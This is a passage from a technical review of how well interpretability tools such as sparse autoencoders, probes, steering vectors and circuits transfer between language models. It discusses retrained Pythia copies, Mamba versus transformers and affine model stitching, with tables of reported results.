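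He trained an SAE on one copy, applied it unchanged to another, and measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. He then fitted a single rotation between the two copies, using one batch of text, and tried again. These are the results for Pythia-70m, as ranges over different points in the network:

| Measure | Without rotation | After rotation |
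|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation between a feature's activity in the two copies | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Share of features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so the copies' coordinates were about as unrelated as possible. McCann concludes that a single matrix multiplication can transfer a feature interpretation from one model to another.

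The last two rows of the table support a weaker conclusion. After rotation, at most about half of the features were active on roughly the same tokens in both copies, and at some points in the network only 15% were. The high explained variance may mainly show that the two copies' activations have a similar mean and covariance. In the bracket model, an SAE rebuilt random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations almost as well as it rebuilt the rotated activations (0.94 to 0.98, against 0.98 to 0.99). Reusing labels requires each feature to respond to the same things in both models, which correlation tests much more directly.

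McCann also compared the weights of the bracket models. To make this easier, he gave four copies the same fixed input and output weights as the original. Three of the four then produced almost the same outputs as the original. But even after he searched over all the known symmetries, including rotation and the reordering of heads and neurons, the weights still differed by more than 200 times the limit he had set in advance.

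In a second test, he disabled each of ten components in turn and recorded how much the error rose. The increases in the original model and in a copy had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69, below the 0.99 he had required. So two models with almost the same behaviour depended on their components to quite different degrees.

These results led him to predict that tools defined on activations, such as SAEs, probes and steering vectors, will transfer better than tools defined on weights or components, once researchers have applied the rotation. A plausible reason is that many different weight settings inside an MLP or attention module produce the same outputs, so the weights can differ more than the activations. If he is right, SAEs and probes will be easier to reuse than circuits.

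The evidence for steering vectors is thinner. McCann built three from one Pythia-70m copy, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them to other copies without rotating them. The vectors changed the outputs of those copies 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original's. This shows that the vectors don't carry over properly without rotation, but the effect of rotating them still needs testing. McCann says models above 10 billion parameters also still need testing.

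### How closely a recipe can reproduce a model

All of these experiments assume that a researcher can hold everything except the seed fixed. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found this harder than it sounds while studying subliminal learning in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained a "teacher" model to prefer some animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student often picked up the preference, even though the numbers have nothing to do with animals.

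Previous work had suggested that teacher and student must share their initial weights. Testing this required copies of Pythia-160M that differed only in their initialization, and EleutherAI's public PolyPythia collection appeared to include three. Tang and colleagues compared the saved weights and found that all three had trained from the original model's starting point. The copies' weights differed from the original's at step 0 but were identical to them by step 1.

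The only difference left by the seeds seems to have been in the optimizer, which keeps running averages of past gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the weights) and still held one gradient from the discarded weights. By the end of training, these models' weights were about as far from the original's as those of models trained on the data in a different order.

The team therefore retrained the model themselves, making new copies with different initial weights and also repeating the original recipe twice with the original seed. The two reproductions differed "much more than one might expect". One used a newer version of the training software, which lowered the learning rate on a different schedule, so the total learning rate over training was about 6% higher. This model improved much less at subliminal learning during training than the others did. The other reproduction used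 the old software but 8 processors instead of 32, which changes the order in which rounding errors accumulate. It matched the original better, but transfer between the two was only about as strong as between models with the same initial weights and different data orders.

The next table shows how transfer in the Pythia models depended on what teacher and student shared. A student counts as successful if it preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did. The gain is relative to that student's own control.

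| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

This test measures behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence of internal similarity. It suggests that copies with the same initial weights are more alike than copies with different ones, at least for Pythia. The pattern didn't hold for OLMo, another family of open models, where students with different initial weights but the same training text succeeded more often (48%) than students with the same initial weights but different text (37%).

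A comparison that treated the three PolyPythia models as if they had independent random starts would have overestimated how much interpretability work carries over. The retraining results also mean that a laboratory repeating its own training recipe after a software update can't assume it will get the same network back, even with the same seed.

### Two dictionaries for one model

Some of the mismatch in these comparisons comes from the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model fixed and trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the SAEs' initial weights.

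The entries of a dictionary have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired entries between dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing between two lists. They ran it once on the entries' encoder rows and once on their decoder columns. They counted an entry as shared only if it had the same partner in both runs and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 each time.

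By this measure, the two SAEs shared 42% of their entries. For SAEs with 131,072 entries trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. When the researchers compared nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in any one of them had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched entries were good features. One SAE had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description proved accurate in an automated test. The algorithm paired this entry with an almost unrelated one in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.10. Anyone who had trained only the second SAE might well have concluded that the model had no such feature.

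The overlap depends heavily on how researchers build and train the SAE. It fell when the dictionary was larger or more entries could be active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* largest entries and set the rest to zero. Earlier studies of smaller L1-penalised SAEs on GPT-2 had reported more than 90% overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, but not an exhaustive list of the features the model uses.

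Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked what happens to the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 entries on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream. For each entry in one SAE, they counted how many of the others contained a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average entry reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most entries turned up in either nearly all of them or almost none. This figure can't be compared directly with the 42% above because the model, layer, dictionary size and matching rule were all different.

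The stable entries carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and responded mostly to particular words or spellings. Individual unstable entries were not reproducible, but together they covered much the same low-dimensional subspace of activation space in every run.

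Three dimensions are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose one SAE describes a region with the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another uses

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

The directions in the second set are also perpendicular to each other, and any vector in the region can be written as a combination of the directions in either set. But the highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, just under the threshold of 0.7, so a feature-by-feature comparison would find no matches even though both sets describe the same space.

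Unstable features therefore often reflect real structure that the SAE can divide up in several ways. It would be safer to carry over the whole region than its individual directions, although a region of several dimensions is harder to label than a single feature. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable SAEs, without losing explained variance, by pooling the features that recurred across runs.

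### How the tool limits measured carry-over

Suppose a team trains separate SAEs on an old model and a new one and finds that 21% of the entries match. Reading this as "about a fifth of the features carried over" would be a mistake. If retraining an SAE on the *same* model reproduces only 42% of its entries, then two identical models would score 42%, and no pair of models could be expected to do better. If $s$ is this ceiling, $c$ is the true share of features that carry over, and the two sources of mismatch are independent, the measured match is

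$$m \approx s\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c \approx \frac{m}{s} = \frac{0.21}{0.42} = 50\%.$$

The independence assumption is doubtful. Features that an SAE finds reliably tend to be common and important for prediction, and two models are probably most likely to share those same features. If so, $m/s$ is closer to the carry-over among reliably found features, and the figure for all features would be lower. The ceiling has to come from SAEs of the same size and type on the same layer, because each of these affects the overlap.

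A team can avoid this limit by using one dictionary for both models, as McCann did, instead of training a second. The neuron and attention-head comparisons don't use SAEs, so unreliable SAEs can't explain why so few neurons match.

The tool can also make a match look better than it is. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia-70m copy and reports that, at the middle layers, at least 99% of the decoder columns had a close partner in another copy's SAE, with an average best cosine above 0.9. That is hard to reconcile with his finding that the copies differ by a random rotation. In 512 dimensions, such a rotation should leave even the best match among several thousand columns at a cosine of about 0.2.

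One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights and their columns moved little during training, so they would have matched regardless of what the models contained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) observed decoder columns staying near their starting values. Paulo and Belrose similarly warn about Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. All of its SAEs started from the same seed, which probably helps explain why another team could match features between neighbouring layers so well.

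Two dictionaries could agree completely while both missed rare features that an argument for a model's safety might depend on. Korznikov and colleagues tested how many features SAEs recover, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 entries and the correct average number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance. The features they recovered were almost entirely the most common ones.

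## Comparisons across model sizes, training data and architectures

Retrained copies of one model differ only by chance, but a real successor also differs in size, training data or design, and often in all three. Few researchers can afford to train large models that vary one factor at a time, so most of the evidence comes from comparing finished models released for other reasons. These comparisons show how alike two models are, but seldom which difference caused a mismatch.

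### Matching the dictionaries of different models

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared SAEs for eight pairs of language models. One pair was Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their residual streams have 2,304 and 3,584 dimensions, so their feature directions can't be compared entry by entry.

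The team therefore ran the same text through both models and paired each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose token-by-token activity correlated best with its own. This requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so the team chose models that share a tokenizer.

They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose five strongest tokens had no word in common, and cases in which several entries had the same partner. Between 10% and 30% of the pairs remained, typically about 20%.

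They compared the decoder columns of the remaining features using two scores. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) drops the minor directions in each set of columns, finds linear combinations of the rest that correlate as strongly as possible across the two models, and averages the correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every two features within each model, then checks whether the two lists of distances rank in the same order. Rotating either model changes neither score. SVCCA is also fairly insensitive to stretching, which changes the distances that RSA compares.

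As a baseline, Lan and colleagues computed the scores for randomly paired features. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs, and RSA was 0.195, against 0.0004. Both scores are far above the baseline, but the gap between them matters for reuse because the RSA only weakly supports strong universality, while the high SVCCA suggests that a linear map could align much of the two feature sets if it is allowed to stretch some directions.

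The scores depended heavily on the layer. The first layer of every model was no more similar to any other layer than chance would predict. Middle layers matched best, and scores fell again in the later layers. Lan and colleagues suggest that early layers have little content to compare and that late ones may be too specialised.

Groups of related features gave mixed results. Between layers of two small Pythia models, 24 emotion features scored 0.83 on SVCCA, against 0.15 with the pairs shuffled within the group. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, 21 country features scored 0.39 against 0.17, a difference that was not statistically significant.

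Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, successive Meta releases with the same width and number of layers, are the pair that most resembles a model and its replacement. At layer 25, only 7% of the feature pairs survived filtering, and these scored 0.3 on SVCCA. This is limited evidence against carry-over, because the two SAEs differed in size (65,536 and 32,768 entries) and design, and the team tested only this late layer, where scores were low for the other models too.

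Neither 20% nor 0.70 is a carry-over rate. The score covers only pairs that had already passed a similarity test, and the discarded 80% include duplicates and punctuation features that the models may well share. Lan and colleagues concede that a notable fraction of features are specific to one SAE, and that either the models or the SAEs could be the cause. The SAEs probably account for a good part of this, since two SAEs trained on the *same* model can differ in more than half of their features. The text sample was also small, at 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 22,500 for Gemma, so a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 would most likely not have fired at all.

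### Transformers and Mamba

A larger transformer has the same basic architecture as a smaller one, but Mamba is a different kind of language model, called a state-space model. A transformer's attention heads can use information from every earlier token, whereas Mamba compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size state that it updates with each new token. Mamba has no attention heads and hardly any counterpart to a transformer's MLP neurons.

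In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M. Both models use the same tokenizer, were trained on the same text and have a residual stream 768 wide, so the comparison isolates the effect of architecture unusually well. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 entries after every layer of each model. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature, in any layer, that correlated best with it across a million tokens.

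They also ran two comparisons that should match better, because less had changed, and one that should match only by chance:

| What they compared with Pythia-160M's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features from a second SAE on the same model | 0.806 |
| Features of a Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Features of Mamba-130M | 0.681 |
| A random dictionary with the same size and sparsity as Mamba's | below 0.2 |

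Retraining the SAE on the same model lowered the average feature correlation by about a fifth from a perfect score. Comparing Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different seed lowered it by another 0.081, and switching to Mamba, which has a different architecture, lowered it by only 0.044 more. Over a quarter of Pythia's features had a Mamba partner with a correlation above 0.95, and more than 60% matched Mamba about as well as they matched the second Pythia.

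Single neurons matched much less well, with an average best correlation of 0.291 and fewer than 15% above 0.4. This fits the neuron comparisons between copies of GPT-2 and suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between models comes from comparing the wrong unit.

Features also appeared in a similar order in the two models. A feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 most often had its match around layer 12 of Mamba's 24, so a feature's relative depth in one model predicted where its match was in the other.

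Wang and colleagues then looked for the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns, and found a structurally similar one in Mamba. One difference is that Mamba often writes a token's information into its state one position late, when it processes the next token, because a small convolution mixes neighbouring tokens first. Someone who relied on the transformer's circuit diagram would have looked for that information at the token's own position and often missed it.

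### Where the 5% figure comes from

A later paper, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict all this. It reports that only 5% of features are transferable between Mamba and a transformer. The paper is mainly about raising Mamba's performance by amplifying some of its activations, and the 5% figure appears in one sentence of an appendix. The surrounding passage doesn't define "transferable" or give a threshold or a random baseline.

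The same passage also reports an activation similarity of 0.78 and a functional similarity of 0.23 between the two architectures. The activation figure is close to the average correlation that Wang and colleagues found, so the disagreement seems to be mostly about what counts as the same feature. Correlation measures whether two features are active on the same tokens, not what the rest of the network does with them. For example, two features could both fire on opening quotation marks, while one makes a capital letter more likely and the other makes a closing quotation mark more likely later. They would have the same label, but a steering vector or circuit that relied on one might fail with the other.

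The studies also differ in nearly everything else. Mohan and colleagues compared Mamba-130M with GPT-2 Small, which differs in tokenizer and training data as well as architecture. Their SAE compresses each 768-dimensional activation into 230 numbers, which they describe as a low-rank summary rather than a large dictionary. If the 5% refers to these summary dimensions, it is weak evidence about the 24,576 narrower features in each of Wang and colleagues' SAEs.

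So the 5% can't serve as an estimate of carry-over. The comparison by Wang and colleagues has baselines and a known definition, so it deserves much more weight on whether two architectures learn the same kinds of features. It doesn't settle the functional question, and the gap between 0.78 and 0.23 is a reason to test that question properly.

Mohan and colleagues are more optimistic about findings carrying over between model sizes. They report that 78% of features survive across Mamba models of different sizes and that larger models have 14% more. These figures are as poorly defined as the 5%. More concretely, they found an apparent bottleneck, where information passes through a narrow set of parameters, 83–88% of the way through each of three Mamba models. They had to rerun their procedure on each model to find it.

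### Circuits at larger scale

Early work on circuits in bigger models was fairly encouraging. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, picks the letter of the right option in multiple-choice questions. The standard methods worked at that size and identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs. The explanation of the heads was less successful. They seemed partly to track an option's position in the list, but this accounted for only some of their behaviour when random letters replaced the usual ones.

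*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits for simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Different attention heads sometimes took over a particular job during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The algorithms and the types of component also recurred across model sizes. This is weak universality, and it suggests that a circuit worked out in a small model could at least guide the search for the corresponding circuit in a large one.

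Both studies described circuits mainly in terms of whole attention heads and MLPs, on narrow tasks. More recent papers examine how stable a circuit is within a single model, a question that comes before any comparison between models.

### How far a circuit recurs within one model

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and measured how much the circuits overlapped. The six tasks included two-digit addition, logic puzzles, multiple-choice science questions and indirect object identification, in which the model reads something like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a drink to" and should continue with "Anna".

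For each prompt, they made an altered version with a different answer. They then estimated how much each unit of the model contributed to the right answer, by approximating the effect of swapping in that unit's activation from the altered prompt. The top-scoring 10% of units form the prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task circuit, $S_P$, contains every unit that appears in at least a share $P$ of the prompt circuits. Reuse is the average fraction of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

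$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

Suppose four prompts have the circuits {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, E, F}, {A, C, G, H} and {A, B, I, J}. With $P$ at 50%, the task circuit is {A, B, C}, because each component appears in at least two of the four circuits. It covers three quarters of the first prompt's circuit and half of each of the others, for an average reuse of 56%. With $P$ at 100%, the task circuit is only {A}, and reuse falls to 25%.

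Li and Subramani did this at three levels of detail in Gemma-2-2B. The table gives their results with $P$ at 50%. The last column shows how much more accuracy a task lost when they disabled its own circuit than when they disabled another task's, as a share of the task's normal accuracy.

| Unit | Number in the model | Reuse | Extra damage to the circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 234 | 91–100% | −0.2% |
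| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 425,984 | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Reuse of feature circuits was 41% for addition, 29% for a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, 22% for indirect object identification, and only 2–5% for the logic puzzles and the two sets of science questions. When a feature had to appear in 75% of the prompt circuits to count, no task exceeded 8.4%.

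The 91–100% reuse of whole components is evidence that MLPs matter more than heads on these tasks by this method, but it reveals very little about how Gemma adds numbers. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLPs, and a circuit of 10% of its components has 24 members. On addition, the average circuit contained 23.7 MLPs and 0.3 attention heads. If each prompt's circuit were 24 MLPs picked at random from the 26, every MLP would appear in about 92% of the circuits, all 26 would enter the task circuit, and reuse would be 100%. The near-zero figure in the last column supports the same conclusion, because disabling another task's circuit did just as much damage as disabling the task's own.

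Such a coarse circuit would probably carry over to a new model easily, because "the MLPs matter" is true of most transformers. A feature circuit is more informative but much harder to carry over. If a researcher traces one prompt and finds that a successor uses the same features on it, the result may not hold for other prompts, even in the original model.

The features that recur aren't always the ones that determine the answer. On indirect object identification, Li and Subramani disabled the 256 features in the task circuit, and Gemma still got every answer right. Disabling each prompt's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the correct name. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt. Transferring only the shared features would therefore leave out those that determine the answer.

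The choice of method also affects which circuit is found. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with another way of scoring units. For the same model and task, the two methods' component circuits overlapped by 0.23 on average (shared members divided by all members), while circuits found by the same method for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A laboratory that upgraded its circuit-finding software between releases could easily mistake the effect of the software for a change in the model.

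They tested models of up to 4 billion parameters on tasks that need only a short answer, and they acknowledge that larger models might have circuits that are both stable and specific. They also followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model, through training and found that reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. This makes "the circuit" a less definite thing to carry over, but it doesn't contradict Tigges and colleagues, since an algorithm can survive while the exact set of parts varies more between prompts.

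### One task, several mechanisms

Some of this variation may be real, because the model may use different mechanisms for prompts that people treat as the same task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by writing several versions of one task that differed in wording, length or subject matter. They found a circuit for each version and checked whether it also worked on the others. They measured faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer and 0 if it does no better than the model with everything disabled.

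Across three models and 136 pairs of task versions, both circuits worked on each other's version in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. About three quarters of the pairs came from a single task, in which the model reads a list of boxes and their contents and says what one of them contains, so the totals mostly describe that task. One circuit in Qwen2.5-7B, found on questions about the first item in the list, had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

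Continuing a repeated sequence, the behaviour behind the induction circuit, was the most stable. All nine pairs worked in both directions in all three models. This may help explain why the circuit Wang and colleagues recognised in Mamba was the induction circuit. It is the best-known example of a universal circuit, but it may be more universal than most.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit can get a good faithfulness score while mixing separate mechanisms. They combined arithmetic prompts with box prompts and extracted a single circuit from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, although the circuits extracted for each task separately failed on the other task (−0.17 and 0.12). Most of the combined circuit's connections came from one or the other of the separate circuits. So a transferred circuit that passes the faithfulness test on a new model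 may still be a mixture of mechanisms.

### What two code models share

Another way to compare models is to fix a list of concepts in advance and check how each model handles each one. Programming languages suit this well because their grammar supplies the list. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) did this for 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts in two models from different companies, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

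For a concept such as the `for` loop, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that use it and 50 that use the word "for" in another way, such as in a comment or a variable name. At each layer, the units in the MLP's output that are strongly active on all the loop prompts form a set $A$, and those strongly active on all the other prompts form a set $B$. The concept fraction is the share of $A$ that is not in $B$. If $A$ has 100 units and 70 of them are also in $B$, the concept fraction is 30%. Because this ratio is computed within one model, it can be compared across models without aligning their coordinates.

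The two models largely agreed on *which* concepts have a high fraction. The rank correlation was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust, so the ranking in one model accounts for a little over 40% of the variation in the other's. They disagreed on most other things:

| Measure | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Layers where the concept fraction peaks | About 17–19 of 28 | 6–7 of 32 |
| Set $A$ for six simple Python keywords, such as `import` and `break` | Large by layers 2–3 | Almost empty until layers 10–12, then grows steadily |
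| Average overlap between units for equivalent Python and Rust constructs | 0.199 | 0.387 |
| Tight cluster for Rust's type-and-trait keywords | Yes | Not detected |

Wilam concludes that an inventory of concepts measured on one model is a usable starting point for another, but that anything tied to a particular layer needs to be measured again. Qwen's peak comes about two thirds of the way through the network and DeepSeek's about a fifth, whereas relative depth matched closely between Pythia and Mamba. Wang and colleagues' models had the same width and training text, which competing models usually don't, so Wilam's result is probably closer to what a team would find in practice.

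The differences may still be partly a product of the measurement. Wilam counted a unit as active if its value exceeded 0.5 in either model, and a fixed cut-off could produce different layer profiles just because one model's activations are larger. Linear probes on Qwen could tell the concept from the bare word with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer, so the information is not confined to the layer where this measure peaks. The causal evidence is also thin. In Qwen on Python, disabling a concept's own units damaged that concept more than disabling random units did for four of seven concepts; two other cases were marginal and one failed. Wilam has not run this test on Rust or on DeepSeek, and plans to try a third model.

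### How much work a similarity score could save

Lan et al. and Wang et al. needed an SAE for each model they compared to calculate their scores. A team using their methods therefore has to train an SAE on the new model before it can learn that its old features reappear there. It can then save only the labelling work, by copying each old feature's description to the matching new feature, and automated pipelines increasingly do the labelling anyway.

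Even that saving depends on how close the match is. If two rare features are either on or off and fire equally often, their correlation is roughly the share of one feature's tokens on which the other also fires. At 0.95, copying the label is probably safe. At 0.7, the new feature misses about 30% of the tokens on which the old one fired and fires on as many others. That may not matter for a label like "French text", but it is a large error for a monitor. By Wang and colleagues' figures, somewhat over half of Pythia's features had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.7, and over a quarter had one above 0.95. The 0.95 threshold is the better guide to which labels need no further checking.

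The match rate also depends on which model it is measured from. If the old model has 100 features, the new one has 200, and every old feature has an exact partner, the match rate is 100% for the old model but 50% for the new one. A team that has to explain the new model needs the lower figure. Lan and colleagues matched from the smaller model's dictionary in their main comparisons. They found similar results in the other direction, but those scores again covered only the pairs that survived filtering.

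A p-value doesn't help here, because it shows only that random pairing would rarely do as well, and with hundreds of features even a weak resemblance can pass that test. Averages across features also hide weak matches, because a few thousand common features can produce a high score even if the rare ones match poorly.

At most, these comparisons support the claim that knowing a circuit in one model shortens the search for it in another, where the result would still need testing on varied prompts. None of the studies timed an analysis with and without the earlier results, so they don't measure how much shorter the search becomes.

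## Experiments that carry interpretability tools from one model to another

Moving a tool from one model to another tests reuse more directly than matching features does. Researchers have learned maps between two models' activations, used them to transfer SAEs, probes and steering vectors, and checked whether the tools still worked. Some worked as well as tools built for the new model, while others did little better than random directions. Much of the difference seems to come from the text used to fit the map.

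### Fitting a stitch

Researchers call such a map a stitch. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted stitches between a smaller model A and a larger model B of the same family, one in each direction:

$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = P_\uparrow h_A + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = P_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow.$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the residual-stream vectors that the two models produce for the same token. Each map is affine, meaning a matrix plus an offset. It can rotate, stretch and shift activations but not bend them, so it can only succeed if the two models already organise information in similar ways. Training minimises, averaged over tokens,

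$$\|T_\uparrow(h_A)-h_B\|^2 + \|T_\downarrow(h_B)-h_A\|^2 + \alpha\|T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A))-h_A\|^2 + \alpha\|T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B))-h_B\|^2,$$

with each term divided by the number of entries in the vector. The first two terms make each map reproduce the other model's activations. The last two make the maps undo each other, so that a vector sent to the other model and back returns roughly unchanged. Chen and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ and settled on 1.

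They used activations from 180,000 samples of web text. For each pair, they picked a layer in A and stitched it to the most similar layer in B, as measured by SVCCA, which Lan and colleagues used for feature dictionaries. To test a stitch, they ran the early layers of one model, mapped the result into the other model and ran its later layers. The table gives the average next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so lower is better.

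| Pair (A, B) | A alone | B alone | Start in A, finish in B | Start in B, finish in A | B to A and back to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models' performance as close to that of the originals and take this as support for weak universality. That seems generous. The stitches clearly carry a lot of information, but none of the six stitched models beat the smaller model running alone, and only the one from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium equalled it. Going from Gemma-2-2B to 9B raised the loss by 0.92 over the 9B model's own, so the typical probability of the correct token fell to about 40% of its value in the original 9B model.

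### Turning an SAE for one model into an SAE for another

Suppose a team has an SAE for model A and wants one for B. It could take an activation from B, map it down to A, apply the old SAE and map the reconstruction back up. Because both maps are affine, these three steps collapse into a single new SAE. Chen and colleagues' SAEs also add a constant vector $b_{\text{out}}$ to the reconstruction, so

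$$\begin{aligned}
T_\uparrow\big(\text{SAE}(T_\downarrow(h_B))\big) &= P_\uparrow\big[W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}(P_\downarrow h_B+b_\downarrow)+b_{\text{in}}\big)+b_{\text{out}}\big]+b_\uparrow\\
&= (P_\uparrow W_{\text{out}})\,\sigma\big((W_{\text{in}}P_\downarrow)h_B+(W_{\text{in}}b_\downarrow+b_{\text{in}})\big)+(P_\uparrow b_{\text{out}}+b_\uparrow).
\end{aligned}$$

The new encoder matrix is $W_{\text{in}}P_\downarrow$ and the new dictionary is $P_\uparrow W_{\text{out}}$. The offsets shift the origin without changing any feature's direction. If the two models differed only by a rotation $R$, then $P_\uparrow$ would be $R$ and $P_\downarrow$ would be $R^\top$, and the result would be the rotated SAE that McCann used on retrained copies of Pythia.

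The new dictionary's vectors have the right length for B, but each is a combination of the columns of $P_\uparrow$, which has only as many columns as A has dimensions. Say A has two dimensions, B has three, and $P_\uparrow$ sends $(1,0)$ to $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(0,1,0)$. Every transferred feature then has a zero in its third entry, so if two of B's activations differ only in that entry, the SAE cannot reconstruct the difference. The encoder has the same problem, since it uses only two numbers computed from B's activation. For the Gemma pair, the transferred SAE works in at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions, however many entries its dictionary has.

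Chen and colleagues compared each original SAE on the smaller model with the transferred version on the larger one, before any further training. The loss columns show how much next-token loss increases when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation.

| Pair | Unexplained variance, original | Unexplained variance, transferred | Added loss, original | Added loss, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
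| Pythia | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The transferred SAEs explain 48–61% of the variance, while McCann's rotated SAEs explained 85–99% when moved between same-sized copies. SAEs that explain as little as the transferred ones would not be much use for analysing a new model.

The dimension limit, which Chen and colleagues offer as a partial explanation, can't be the main one for GPT-2. Mapping GPT-2 medium's activations down to the small model and back also passes them through 768 dimensions, and the first table shows that this raised the loss by only 0.04. Inserting the SAE between the two maps raised it by 0.96. A more likely explanation is that the mapped-down activations differ from those the SAE was trained on, so its features fire at the wrong strengths or on the wrong tokens.

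### Using the transferred SAE as a starting point

A team could also keep training the transferred SAE on the new model. This removes the dimension limit, since training can move each entry anywhere in the larger space. On the Pythia pair, an SAE that started this way reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% fewer arithmetic operations than one that started from random weights. That count includes the stitch, which takes roughly 1% of the operations in a full SAE training run.

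The method saves computation only if the team already has an SAE for the smaller model. Training that SAE took about two thirds as many operations as training the larger model's SAE, so training it just for a better starting point would use more computation than it saves. A team replacing an old model would normally have the old model's SAE already. For small dictionaries, the stitch took more computation than it saved. The new SAE also tended to inherit entries that never fire. All of these estimates assume that the team has stored the activations in advance.

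The transferred dictionary entries moved less during this training than entries that started from random directions. Their old labels might therefore be reusable too, which could be worth more than the saved computing. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the entries kept the same meaning after training, and an entry that starts close to its final direction can still end up responding to something slightly different.

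### Structural and semantic features

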